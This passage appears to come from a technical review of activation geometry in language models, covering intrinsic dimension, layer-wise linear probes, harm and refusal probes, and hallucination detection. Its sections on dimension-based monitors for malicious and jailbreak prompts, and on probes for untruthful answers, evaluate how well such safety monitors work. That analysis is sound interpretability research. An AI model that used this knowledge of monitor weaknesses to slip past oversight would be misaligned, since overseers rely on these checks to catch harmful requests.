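Some papers use "intrinsic dimension" for a quite different quantity, which they compute from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components. One version counts the components that together explain, say, 99% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio,

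$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $m$ when $m$ components share the variance equally. (Researchers have used a third linear count, effective rank, on models trained to give wrong answers.) Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2, because the circle curves through a plane. The error can also go the other way. If a cloud has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along nineteen others, its participation ratio is 1.4, although it extends in twenty directions.

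The choice of dimension measure can determine whether a correlation appears. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) measured how well each layer's activations predict brain scans of people listening to podcasts, and correlated this with the layer's dimension. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.90 for the GRIDE dimension and 0.86 for the 99% count, but −0.05 for the participation ratio.

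*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) applies the counting method to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and labels the result intrinsic dimension. A couple of components explain over 95% of the variance throughout the first 60% of the layers, and the count rises only after that. The count is therefore low and flat at the depths where neighbour-based estimates tend to peak. One or two directions with very large variance would be enough to cause this difference, just as a single dominant component can create a block in a CKA map.

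### The rise and fall across depth

The humped profile first became known from image classifiers. In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of these networks' activations rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output, a shape that Yin and colleagues call a hunchback. Ansuini and colleagues also found that networks with a lower dimension at the last layer tended to be more accurate. This link with accuracy has not carried over well to language models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studied 28 of them on multiple-choice questions and found only a weak relation between last-layer dimension and accuracy, which disappeared among the models that beat the baseline.

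Cheng and colleagues conducted the most careful study of the peak in language models. They took five base models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, gave them 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a broad mix of web text, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. In four of the models, the dimension starts to climb at around layer 6 or 7, and the peak is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak comes later, at about layers 17 to 23. All five models have a second peak near the output, which is usually smaller, though in OLMo-7B it is as high as the first.

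Two controls suggest that the first peak depends on processing language and isn't a by-product of the architecture. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens in each corpus before cutting it into passages, the dimension stayed low at every layer. They also measured Pythia at several points during training, and the peak grew and sharpened over time. The earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000, so their description of the peak as absent in untrained models is based on a barely trained model.

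The researchers trained small classifiers on each layer to find out what the model does at these depths. Information about surface form, such as sentence length, starts to fade at about the layer where the peak in dimension begins. Classifiers that detect swapped words, an out-of-place noun or clauses in the wrong order reach their best or nearly best accuracy within the peak. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also do so, and they stay about equally accurate in all later layers. Toxic comments are the closest thing to harmful requests in this study. The toxicity result suggests that a linear probe for harm might do poorly before the peak, but it doesn't identify any one layer after that as the best.

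Other studies also find a hump, but they differ on its details. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak TwoNN dimension of about 19 to 22 in all six of its models, although their widths range from 768 to 2,048. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak rises with model size within the Pythia family. Joshi and colleagues saw a clear hump in what each MLP step adds, but a smoother and more nearly monotonic curve in the residual stream, as one would expect because the stream accumulates every earlier addition. On some of their tasks, accuracy read from intermediate layers jumped just after the peak. They call this a correlation and do not claim that the peak causes the model to settle on an answer. In Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy started to rise at a dip in dimension instead.

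### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Shuffling the text lowers the dimension in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues but raises it in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025). Both results can be right because the two studies measure different clouds of points. Cheng and colleagues build one cloud from many passages, with one point for each passage's last token, while Viswanathan and colleagues build a separate cloud for each prompt, with one point for each of its 1,024 tokens.

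Across many coherent passages, the activations at the last token can differ in many ways because the model has combined each context into a different meaning. One passage may end in the middle of a legal argument and another in a joke. Shuffling the text leaves the model little to combine, so the activation at the last token probably reflects little more than the last few words. The activations then vary in fewer ways, and their dimension falls.

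The tokens in a coherent prompt share a topic and a context, so their activations are related. Shuffling the tokens breaks those relationships, so the activations scatter and their dimension rises. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the dimension rose steadily as they cut a prompt into smaller blocks and shuffled them. Replacing just 10% of the words with random ones had a measurable effect.

A single prompt also tends to have a higher dimension when its text is harder for the model to predict. Average surprisal measures this difficulty, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Across 2,244 prompts, those with higher average surprisal tended to have a higher dimension in all four models, starting from the early layers. For OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

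A toy calculation by Viswanathan and colleagues shows why one might expect this. If a model's predictions spread evenly over all the ways to divide probability among $D$ words, the average entropy (uncertainty) of a prediction is

$$\langle S\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k} - 1 \approx \ln D - 0.42.$$

Spreading a prediction evenly over 20 possible next words instead of 10 raises the number of dimensions from 1.93 to 2.60, so more dimensions at the output go with more uncertainty about the next token. Real predictions are not spread evenly, and the measured correlation between dimensions and uncertainty at Llama's output was a moderate 0.6.

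### Detecting malicious prompts from the profile

Viswanathan and colleagues then tried the profile as a safety monitor. They computed the dimension of each prompt's token cloud at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a linear classifier on these numbers to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Many of the malicious prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The three datasets each had 3,000 prompts of either kind, between 500 and 1,000 tokens long. For comparison, they tested two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and a second linear classifier that uses the entropy of the next-token predictions read from each layer.

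| Dataset | Dimension profile | Entropy profile | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | Dimension profile, 100–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

An accuracy of 90 to 94% is impressive for one number per layer, especially since those numbers contain no information about directions in the activations. But they may reflect how predictable the text is rather than whether it is malicious, since dimension tracks surprisal and the entropy profile does slightly better on two of the three datasets. Jailbreak prompts often contain role-play, odd formatting and repeated instructions, which could make the text more or less predictable whether or not the request is harmful.

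Style is another possibility, and it seems quite likely for the Attack dataset. The dataset's source contained only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign half from the Pile, a general collection of web pages, code, books and papers. A classifier could do well on this dataset by distinguishing chatbot instructions from ordinary documents.

Prompt length also affects the estimate. A longer prompt puts more points in the cloud, so the nearest neighbours are closer and the estimate describes a finer scale. In their earlier experiments they cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens to avoid this bias, but here the lengths vary by up to a factor of two. When they split the Malicious and Attack prompts into bands 100 tokens wide, accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.97, so length probably doesn't fully explain the results for those two. They report no classifier that uses only length or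 only surprisal.

The Jailbreak dataset offers the best evidence that dimension adds information beyond entropy, because the entropy profile reaches only 0.65 there. In Llama, dimension and the entropy of the intermediate predictions are negatively correlated (about −0.5) around layer 20, so the two profiles are not interchangeable. But on Jailbreak prompts shorter than 500 tokens, the dimension profile drops to between 0.59 and 0.68, while the entropy profile rises to between 0.88 and 0.98. Such a large reversal suggests that the dataset's long prompts are unusual in some way. Estimates from short prompts are also noisier, which may account for part of the drop.

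A convincing test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length, format and average surprisal. Even a positive result would be little evidence about refusal, because the model was apparently the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no safety training.

### Local dimension and untruthful answers

The estimators so far give one number for a whole cloud. Local intrinsic dimension gives one for each point. With $Q_j$ the distance from an answer's activation $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour among other answers, the standard formula is

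$$\hat m(x) = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

For $T=2$ this is the TwoNN estimate from a single point. In 2024 Yin and colleagues proposed it as a sign of untruthful answers. They hypothesized that an incorrect answer takes more dimensions to describe because it mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own, whereas a correct answer continues human text naturally. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the TwoNN dimension was 10.1 for Llama-2's correct answers and 15.5 for its incorrect ones.

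The method's average AUROC over four question-answering datasets was 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.694 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The method used the layer just after the one with the highest total local dimension, because detection worked best one or two layers after that peak.

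The score was only loosely local. It used 500 neighbours from sets of 2,000 answers, and accuracy kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the whole set. The score may therefore have depended more on an answer's position relative to all the others than on the local geometry around it.

In later tests, the method did little better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.56 for a Mistral model. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported scores between 0.51 and 0.58. These scores may be lower than the original ones partly because the studies decide differently which answers are correct. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, so a correct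 answer can be marked wrong for being long. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge any answer that did not match exactly. The later scores suggest that local dimension is nearly useless for detecting lies, and even the original study tested for mistakes rather than deception.

### Choosing a layer at the first effective peak

Wang and colleagues had more success using dimension to choose a layer and leaving the detection itself to a trained probe. The task was to detect hallucinations, fluent answers that are factually wrong. Their criterion, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), works as follows:

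1. Compute the TwoNN dimension $d_\ell$ of the answers' activations at every layer $\ell$, and list the local maxima.
2. Go through them from the shallowest to the deepest. Discard a maximum at layer $\ell$ if the dimension $w$ layers later is higher, $d_{\ell+w} > d_\ell$, and the dimension rises at every step from $\ell+1$ to $\ell+w$.
3. Choose the first maximum that remains, or the shallowest if none does.

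Suppose that the dimensions over eleven layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 14, 16, 15, 13, 12, 15 and 18, and $w$ is 3. Layer 2 is a local maximum, but the curve then climbs from 9 through 11 to 14, so the rule discards it. The dimension peaks at 16 in layer 6 and then declines, so the rule selects that layer. Taking the highest value would select layer 11 instead. The rule avoids that layer because late peaks, according to Wang and colleagues, come from the return of surface details as the model prepares its next token.

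The results support choosing the first peak over the highest. With $w=7$, using the first peak gave an average AUROC over five question-answering datasets of 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.684 at the layer of maximum dimension. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.853 and 0.807.

FEPoID compares less favourably with ordinary trial and error, which trains a probe at each layer and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. That search scored 0.725 and 0.846, and on a 1-billion-parameter model it did slightly better than FEPoID. FEPoID was clearly better on summaries, scoring 0.771 on Mistral against 0.712 for the search. FEPoID chooses a layer without labels, but the probe still needs them for training (9,000 labelled answers for each question-answering dataset). For all 32 layers of Llama, FEPoID took about 10 seconds and the search about 30.

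For Llama, the choice of token mattered more than the choice between the first peak and the highest one. Its average rose from 0.725 to 0.875 when Wang and colleagues read the activation at the end of the answer's first sentence instead of at the last generated token. Llama tends to keep writing after it has answered, and by the last token it has sometimes contradicted itself or changed the subject. Mistral usually stops after its first sentence, and its average rose only from 0.853 to 0.869, less than it gained from the choice of peak.

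### The two to eight dimensions of correctness

Cho and colleagues ask how many of the dimensions are related to whether an answer is correct. They had 11 models read questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, along with correct and incorrect answers. At each model's best layer, they found the directions whose values vary most closely with correctness, then trained probes on the first one, the first two, and so on up to 32.

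Every model did best with between 2 and 8 directions. GPT-2 peaked at an AUROC of 0.758 with three directions and fell to 0.621 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B fell only slightly, from 0.951 with two to 0.939 with 32. The decline shows that the extra directions add more noise than information for a probe trained on this amount of data. With more labels, the best number of directions might be higher. A single direction already gave 0.927 for Qwen2.5-14B, so most of the signal lies along one line.

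To test whether the activations influence predicted correctness as well as reveal it, they learned a set of $k$ directions along which swapping coordinates between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction. This worked best with one to five directions in the five models they tried. Their steering experiment is better evidence about behaviour, because it measures the model's answers rather than a prediction about correctness. Moving Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction, from one extreme to the other, changed its error rate from 61% to 52%. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

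These few dimensions differ between datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other benchmarks. On a fourth, HaluEval, they fell below chance, and the correctness direction there was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA (a cosine of 0.08). Training on several datasets together fixed much of this problem in the instruction-tuned models. The finding that correctness occupies 2 to 8 dimensions therefore holds within a dataset, and a monitor built on one set of questions may well fail on another.

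Cho and colleagues also measured the dimension of the whole cloud, and their result is hard to reconcile with the first-peak rule. The dimension fell from between 20 and 55 in the early layers to between 8 and 12 at the layer where the probe worked best. Lower dimension went with better detection, but the correlation was only −0.43, which explains 18% of the variance. The two studies may disagree because Cho and colleagues used a different estimator and their models read prepared answers instead of writing their own. Until someone resolves this, neither a high nor a low dimension reliably indicates a good layer for detecting falsehoods.

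### The peak and refusal

None of these studies links the mid-network peak to refusal or deception. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary text and models without safety training. Wang and colleagues studied wrong answers, which a model can give even when it has no information that contradicts them. The peak is at best a rough guide to where a model has finished analysing its input, and in Llama-3-8B it extends over about a dozen layers.

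Mathematically, a layer could also encode a refusal decision without changing the estimated dimension of a set of prompts. Suppose the layer adds one fixed vector to the activation of every request the model will refuse, moving those requests away from the others. Distances within each group do not change, so if every prompt's two nearest neighbours were already in its own group, every ratio $r_2/r_1$ and the TwoNN estimate stay the same. A linear probe could go from mediocre to perfect at that layer without any change in the dimension profile.

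## How well a linear probe separates two classes at each depth

To measure linear separability across a network, researchers train a separate linear probe on each layer's activations and plot accuracy against depth. They hope the curve will show where a distinction, such as harmful versus harmless or honest versus deceptive, becomes easy for a linear probe to detect.

### Rising accuracy in image classifiers

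Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this method in computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe measures a network's activations without altering them. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on new images was 99% at the input, 77% about halfway through and 31% at the last layer they probed. The error fell from each probed point to the next, with one exception.

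This does not mean that later layers contain more information about the image. If a network computes $Y$ from the input $X$, and then $Z$ from $Y$ alone, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The later layers only put the information in a form that a flat boundary can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw data from the same file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone decide in time to run.

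In a language model, probe accuracy at the final token can also rise with depth because attention moves information there from earlier tokens. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies to all the tokens together. If every prompt ends with the same marker token, the embedding at that position is identical for all prompts, so a probe on it does no better than chance. A few layers later, that position may hold a good summary of the request.

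Even an untrained network can make classes easier to separate. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success at a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put the distinction there, unless the same probe does worse on an untrained copy of the network.

### Margins and the Fisher ratio

For a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the margin of an activation $h$ is its signed distance from the boundary:

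$$m(h) = \frac{w^\top h + b}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The sign of a linear probe's score gives the predicted class, and the score's size divided by the norm of the probe's weights gives the activation's distance from the decision boundary. Many papers skip the division and use the raw score.

Accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes' margins are compared with their spread. Ronald Fisher's ratio from 1936 measures this. With class means $\mu_0, \mu_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0, \sigma_1$, one common form is

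$$J = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}.$$

Suppose the margins in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means are 2 apart. The best threshold is halfway between the means, one standard deviation from each, so 84% of each class falls on the correct side. Here $J = 4/2 = 2$. The AUROC is higher, at 0.92, because it compares one random margin from each class. The difference between these margins has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt 2) = \Phi(\sqrt J)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

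A layer has thousands of possible directions, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the one with the largest $J$. If $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and $\boldsymbol\mu_0, \boldsymbol\mu_1$ their average activations, then

$$w \propto (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_1-\boldsymbol\mu_0).$$

Without the inverse covariance matrix, the LDA direction becomes the difference-in-means direction, which ignores the spread within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two axes, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5 on the first axis and 2 on the second. The difference-in-means direction weights both axes equally, so the second axis adds a lot of noise and the AUROC is 0.75. LDA puts most of its weight on the first axis and reaches 0.93.

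Because $J$ is a ratio, a small gap can separate two classes well if the spread within each class is much smaller. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks the cosine between a prompt's activation and a learned harm direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, it is near zero until about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or more. Harmful and harmless prompts could still be separable before layer 8. If the cosine there averaged 0.04 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each class, the AUROC would be 0.998.

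### Perfect accuracy on random labels

A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, the $d$ weights and the offset. Take $d+1$ activations $x_i$, give each a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ in any way at all, and require

$$w^\top x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

These are $d+1$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. They have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which in a plane means the three points do not lie on one line. So a flat boundary can split $d+1$ or fewer such points under any labelling. With more points this can fail. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

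For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the limit is 4,097 prompts, far above the 256 of a typical refusal study. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens beyond the limit. For $p$ points and $N$ adjustable numbers, the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(N\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{2}}\right)\right],$$

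where erf is the error function. With $N = 4{,}097$, half of all labellings are still separable at 8,194 prompts, but practically none are at 9,000.

The low intrinsic dimension of real activations does little to prevent overfitting, because a slight variation in every direction is enough to put the points in general position. A probe would need large weights to exploit such slight variations, so researchers penalise large weights. They also score the probe on held-out prompts. Near-duplicate prompts have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise memorisation can raise the test score. Researchers also need separate data to choose the layer, since the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

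### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the probe relies on a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for one such shortcut. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

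| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on the first layer is more accurate, but the probe on the second is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probe relies more on the identity of each word, which is easier to read near the input. They also tried a probe with a hidden layer, which scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control. It could therefore memorise most of the control labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

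*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of this control task. In the task, a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, unlike in natural language, and the best model for it is a pure memoriser. The control therefore gives little evidence about shortcuts other than word identity.

Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which needs adapting when the inputs are whole prompts. If every prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new prompts, so control accuracy is about 50% at every layer and subtracting it cannot change which layer looks best. The labels in a useful control have to depend on something that prompts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for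 steps in a model's written reasoning, where success depends partly on how early a step comes. One of its controls gives all steps at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC. For harm, one could assign a random label to each topic or source dataset and see at which layers a probe can learn it.

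### Harm probes in language models

Such controls matter because harmful and harmless prompts often come from different collections. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Cross-validated accuracy in Llama-3-8B was about 99.7% at an early, a middle and the final layer. Differences in vocabulary and style could easily explain this accuracy, though overfitting cannot. Because accuracy is about the same at all three layers, it also doesn't show where the model detects harm.

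*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether harm probes detect more than the words in a prompt. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than a baseline that used only the words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not work on another.

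Studies with more varied data do find a best region, but it differs between studies. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that probes work best in the middle layers, where their F1 score peaks at about 79%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged. Combining layers raised the F1 score by another 8 points. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds malicious prompts easiest to distinguish at about two thirds of the depth of three recent models.

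A probe's accuracy may depend less on the exact layer than on which token it reads. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* trained probes to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next move as it navigated simple mazes. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but probing tokens where the model was about to mention directions raised it by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer.

### Geometry-Lite

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) offer the most thorough comparison of one layer with many. They used nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and prompts from seven safety benchmarks. They trained on 70% of the prompts, kept variants of the same prompt on the same side of the split, and averaged the results over three random splits.

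At the final prompt token of every layer, Geometry-Lite computes three margins, which are positive on the safe side:

- The centroid margin is the distance from the activation to the average unsafe activation, minus its distance to the average safe one.
- The nearest-neighbour margin is the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe training prompts, minus the same average for the eight nearest safe ones.
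- The linear margin is the score of a probe trained at that layer, after scaling each coordinate to the same variance.

Each kind of margin gives a prompt one number per layer, and the method condenses this profile into 13 summaries. For example, if a five-layer model gives a prompt the margins 1, 0.5, −1, −2 and −1.5, the final margin is −1.5, the lowest is −2, and three fifths of the layers are on the unsafe side. These are three of the seven summaries of level. Two more measure movement towards the unsafe side, which totals 3 in this example (0.5 + 1.5 + 1). The last four describe the shape of the profile, including the layer where it first crosses zero (here, layer 3). A logistic regression on all 39 summaries, 13 for each of the three kinds of margin, makes the final prediction.

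The table compares this method with simpler ones. The hard subset consists of three benchmarks that emphasise real users' prompts and human labels. The next column gives the share of unsafe prompts that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The last column gives results for probes trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

| Probe | AUROC, all prompts | AUROC, hard subset | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, unseen benchmark |
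|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.933 | 0.859 | – | – |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.868 | 69% | 0.842 |
| Difference in means, all layers | 0.911 | 0.854 | 57% | 0.889 |
| Linear scores, all layers | 0.954 | 0.886 | 75% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.883 | 75% | 0.898 |

Using every layer detects unsafe prompts better than using the best single layer, especially when the false-alarm rate must be low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Geometry-Lite, which uses every layer, catches 41% of unsafe prompts, compared with 34% for the best single layer. The elaborate summaries add almost nothing to a simple weighted sum of the layers' linear scores. Part of the gain may come from averaging out the errors of many noisy probes that measure much the same signal, so it does not prove that different layers hold different information about harm.

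Across the nine models, the AUROC at the best layer is on average 0.008 higher than at the last layer. Most of this gap comes from the three Gemma models, where it is 0.014 or 0.015. In the Llama and Qwen models it never exceeds 0.005, and in Llama-3.1-8B it is zero. Each test had about 870 prompts, so if the classes were of similar size, a single AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of roughly 0.008. Testing both probes on the same prompts cancels some of this error, and averaging over nine models reduces it further. The gap is therefore probably real, but it is too small to point clearly to one layer.

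In two of the Llama models, the last layer does better on the hard subset than the layer chosen as best. This can happen because Sim and Park choose the best layer by validation on the training data, without looking at the test results.

How far a prompt lies on the unsafe side and for how many layers it stays there best identify it as unsafe. Used alone, the level summaries reach an AUROC of 0.954, the movement summaries 0.900 and the shape summaries 0.851. The point where the profile crosses zero belongs to the shape summaries, the weakest group, though it should be informative if a model recognised harm at one distinct layer.

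### Sharp boundaries on unfamiliar prompts

The all-layer probe based on differences in means does worst on benchmarks used in training but catches up on held-out ones. On held-out ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages, it scores 0.877, compared with 0.751 for the best single layer. When Sim and Park held out each of the three hard benchmarks in turn, the centroid margin alone (0.837) also beat the linear margin (0.825) and all three margins together (0.821).

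They explain this with a separation score equal to $\sqrt J$, averaged over the last third of the layers. When they held out a hard benchmark, the linear probes scored 2.80 on the training data but only 0.85 on that benchmark. The difference-in-means direction's score fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. They conclude that optimised boundaries separate the classes better on familiar data, while directions computed from averages lose less separation on a new benchmark.

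However, much of the linear probes' drop is probably ordinary overfitting. The whole collection had only about 2,900 prompts, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, so a flat boundary could have split the training prompts under any labelling. Sim and Park also tested linear probes whose training mixture included the hard benchmarks. On new prompts from those benchmarks, these probes' separation was about 1.07 on the same scale, so the change of benchmark accounts only for the fall from about 1.07 to 0.85.

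### Picking the layer of maximum separation

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) argue that one layer best separates safe from unsafe prompts and that a simple method finds it. They compute an LDA direction at every layer from 500 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, then measure each direction's AUROC on 100 further prompts. They call the layer with the highest score the GuardLayer and train an ordinary linear probe there.

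The experiments covered four small decoder models, which generate text, and four encoders, which only turn text into vectors. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's F1 was 0.99 on finance prompts but only about 0.75 on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. The probe beat several dedicated safety classifiers, although the comparison favours it because it was trained on labelled examples from each dataset. The title refers to a "single direction", but there is a separate one for each subject area or language.

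To check the choice of layer, Ermellino and colleagues trained probes at every layer on five test sets. The GuardLayer's AUROC was always within 0.015 of the best layer's. This margin is often easy to meet. On human-resources prompts, about 21 of the 29 depths in Llama 3.2 3B meet it. On ToxiGen only about four do, at layers 12 to 16, so finding one of them with 100 prompts is more impressive.

The consistency of a peak across datasets is better evidence that a layer is special than the peak's height on any one dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, layer 13 of 28 has the highest or joint highest AUROC, to two decimal places, on all five test sets. In Qwen2 1.5B, layers 17 and 18 of 28 do so on four of the five. But the last layer of the Llama model is always within about 0.03 of the peak, so the middle layers' advantage is consistent but small.

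Results from the encoder BERT raise the same doubt about vocabulary as those from AdvBench and Alpaca. The AUROC on education prompts is 0.97 at every depth, including the embeddings, which no layer has processed. Word choice is evidently enough to separate those prompts.

The study also claims that the direction has a causal role in the model's decisions, but its experiment cannot show this. Ermellino and colleagues subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe's own direction $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$ from the activation $x$ of an unsafe prompt, then give the result back to the same probe. Its score becomes

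$$w^\top(x-\alpha\hat w)+b = w^\top x + b - \alpha\lVert w\rVert,$$

so the label must flip once $\alpha$ is larger than the margin. A random direction has little effect because, in a space of many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to $w$. The result follows from the algebra whatever the language model does with the activation. To test the model, they would have had to pass the altered activation through the remaining layers and check whether its answer changed.

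## Where harm is recognised and where refusal is decided

The probes and directions described so far mostly come from harmful prompts that a chat model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. They could therefore track either whether the request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. If a model determines these at different layers, the "refusal layer" a method finds depends on which of the two it tracks.

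The usual comparison mixes them completely. Sort prompts into four groups, with average activations $\mu_{HR}$ for harmful requests that the model refuses, $\mu_{HA}$ for harmful requests that it answers, $\mu_{BR}$ for benign requests that it refuses and $\mu_{BA}$ for benign requests that it answers. Holding one property fixed gives a direction for the other:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{BR})+(\mu_{HA}-\mu_{BA})\right], \qquad r_{\text{refuse}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{HA})+(\mu_{BR}-\mu_{BA})\right].$$

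The two parts add up to exactly $\mu_{HR}-\mu_{BA}$, the difference-in-means direction that most studies compute. Activations from the HR and BA groups alone cannot show how much each part contributes at any layer. Separating the parts requires prompts from the other groups, such as harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses.

### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple way to find the relevant depth in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. At each layer, they compare the final-token activations of two normal prompts, $a$ and $a'$, and those of a normal prompt $a$ and a malicious one, $m$. Averaging over many random pairs gives two curves across depth:

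$$c_{NN}(\ell) = \mathrm{mean}\,\cos\!\left(h_\ell(a),h_\ell(a')\right), \qquad c_{NM}(\ell) = \mathrm{mean}\,\cos\!\left(h_\ell(a),h_\ell(m)\right).$$

The first curve is the baseline, because two normal prompts also differ in topic and wording. The gap between the curves is easier to read as an angle, $\arccos c_{NM} - \arccos c_{NN}$. If the average cosines at some layer are $c_{NN} = 0.8$ and $c_{NM} = 0.6$, the angles are 37° and 53°, and the gap is 16°.

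In the four chat models that Li and colleagues studied, a clear gap appears in the middle layers. They saw no such pattern in the matching base models and concluded that safety training creates it. (They could not check this for Phi-3, which has no public base version.)

The gap widens over several layers, so it gives no exact boundaries. To refine the range, Li and colleagues used over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill the process?". They multiplied the weights in a block of layers by a factor above 1 and counted how many harmless requests the model refused, then extended the block by one layer and counted again. If the new layer matters for safety, amplifying it should produce more refusals. Otherwise, its amplified output makes up a larger share of the residual stream and dilutes the contribution of the safety-related layers,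 so refusals should fall. They ended the block where adding another layer stopped raising the count.

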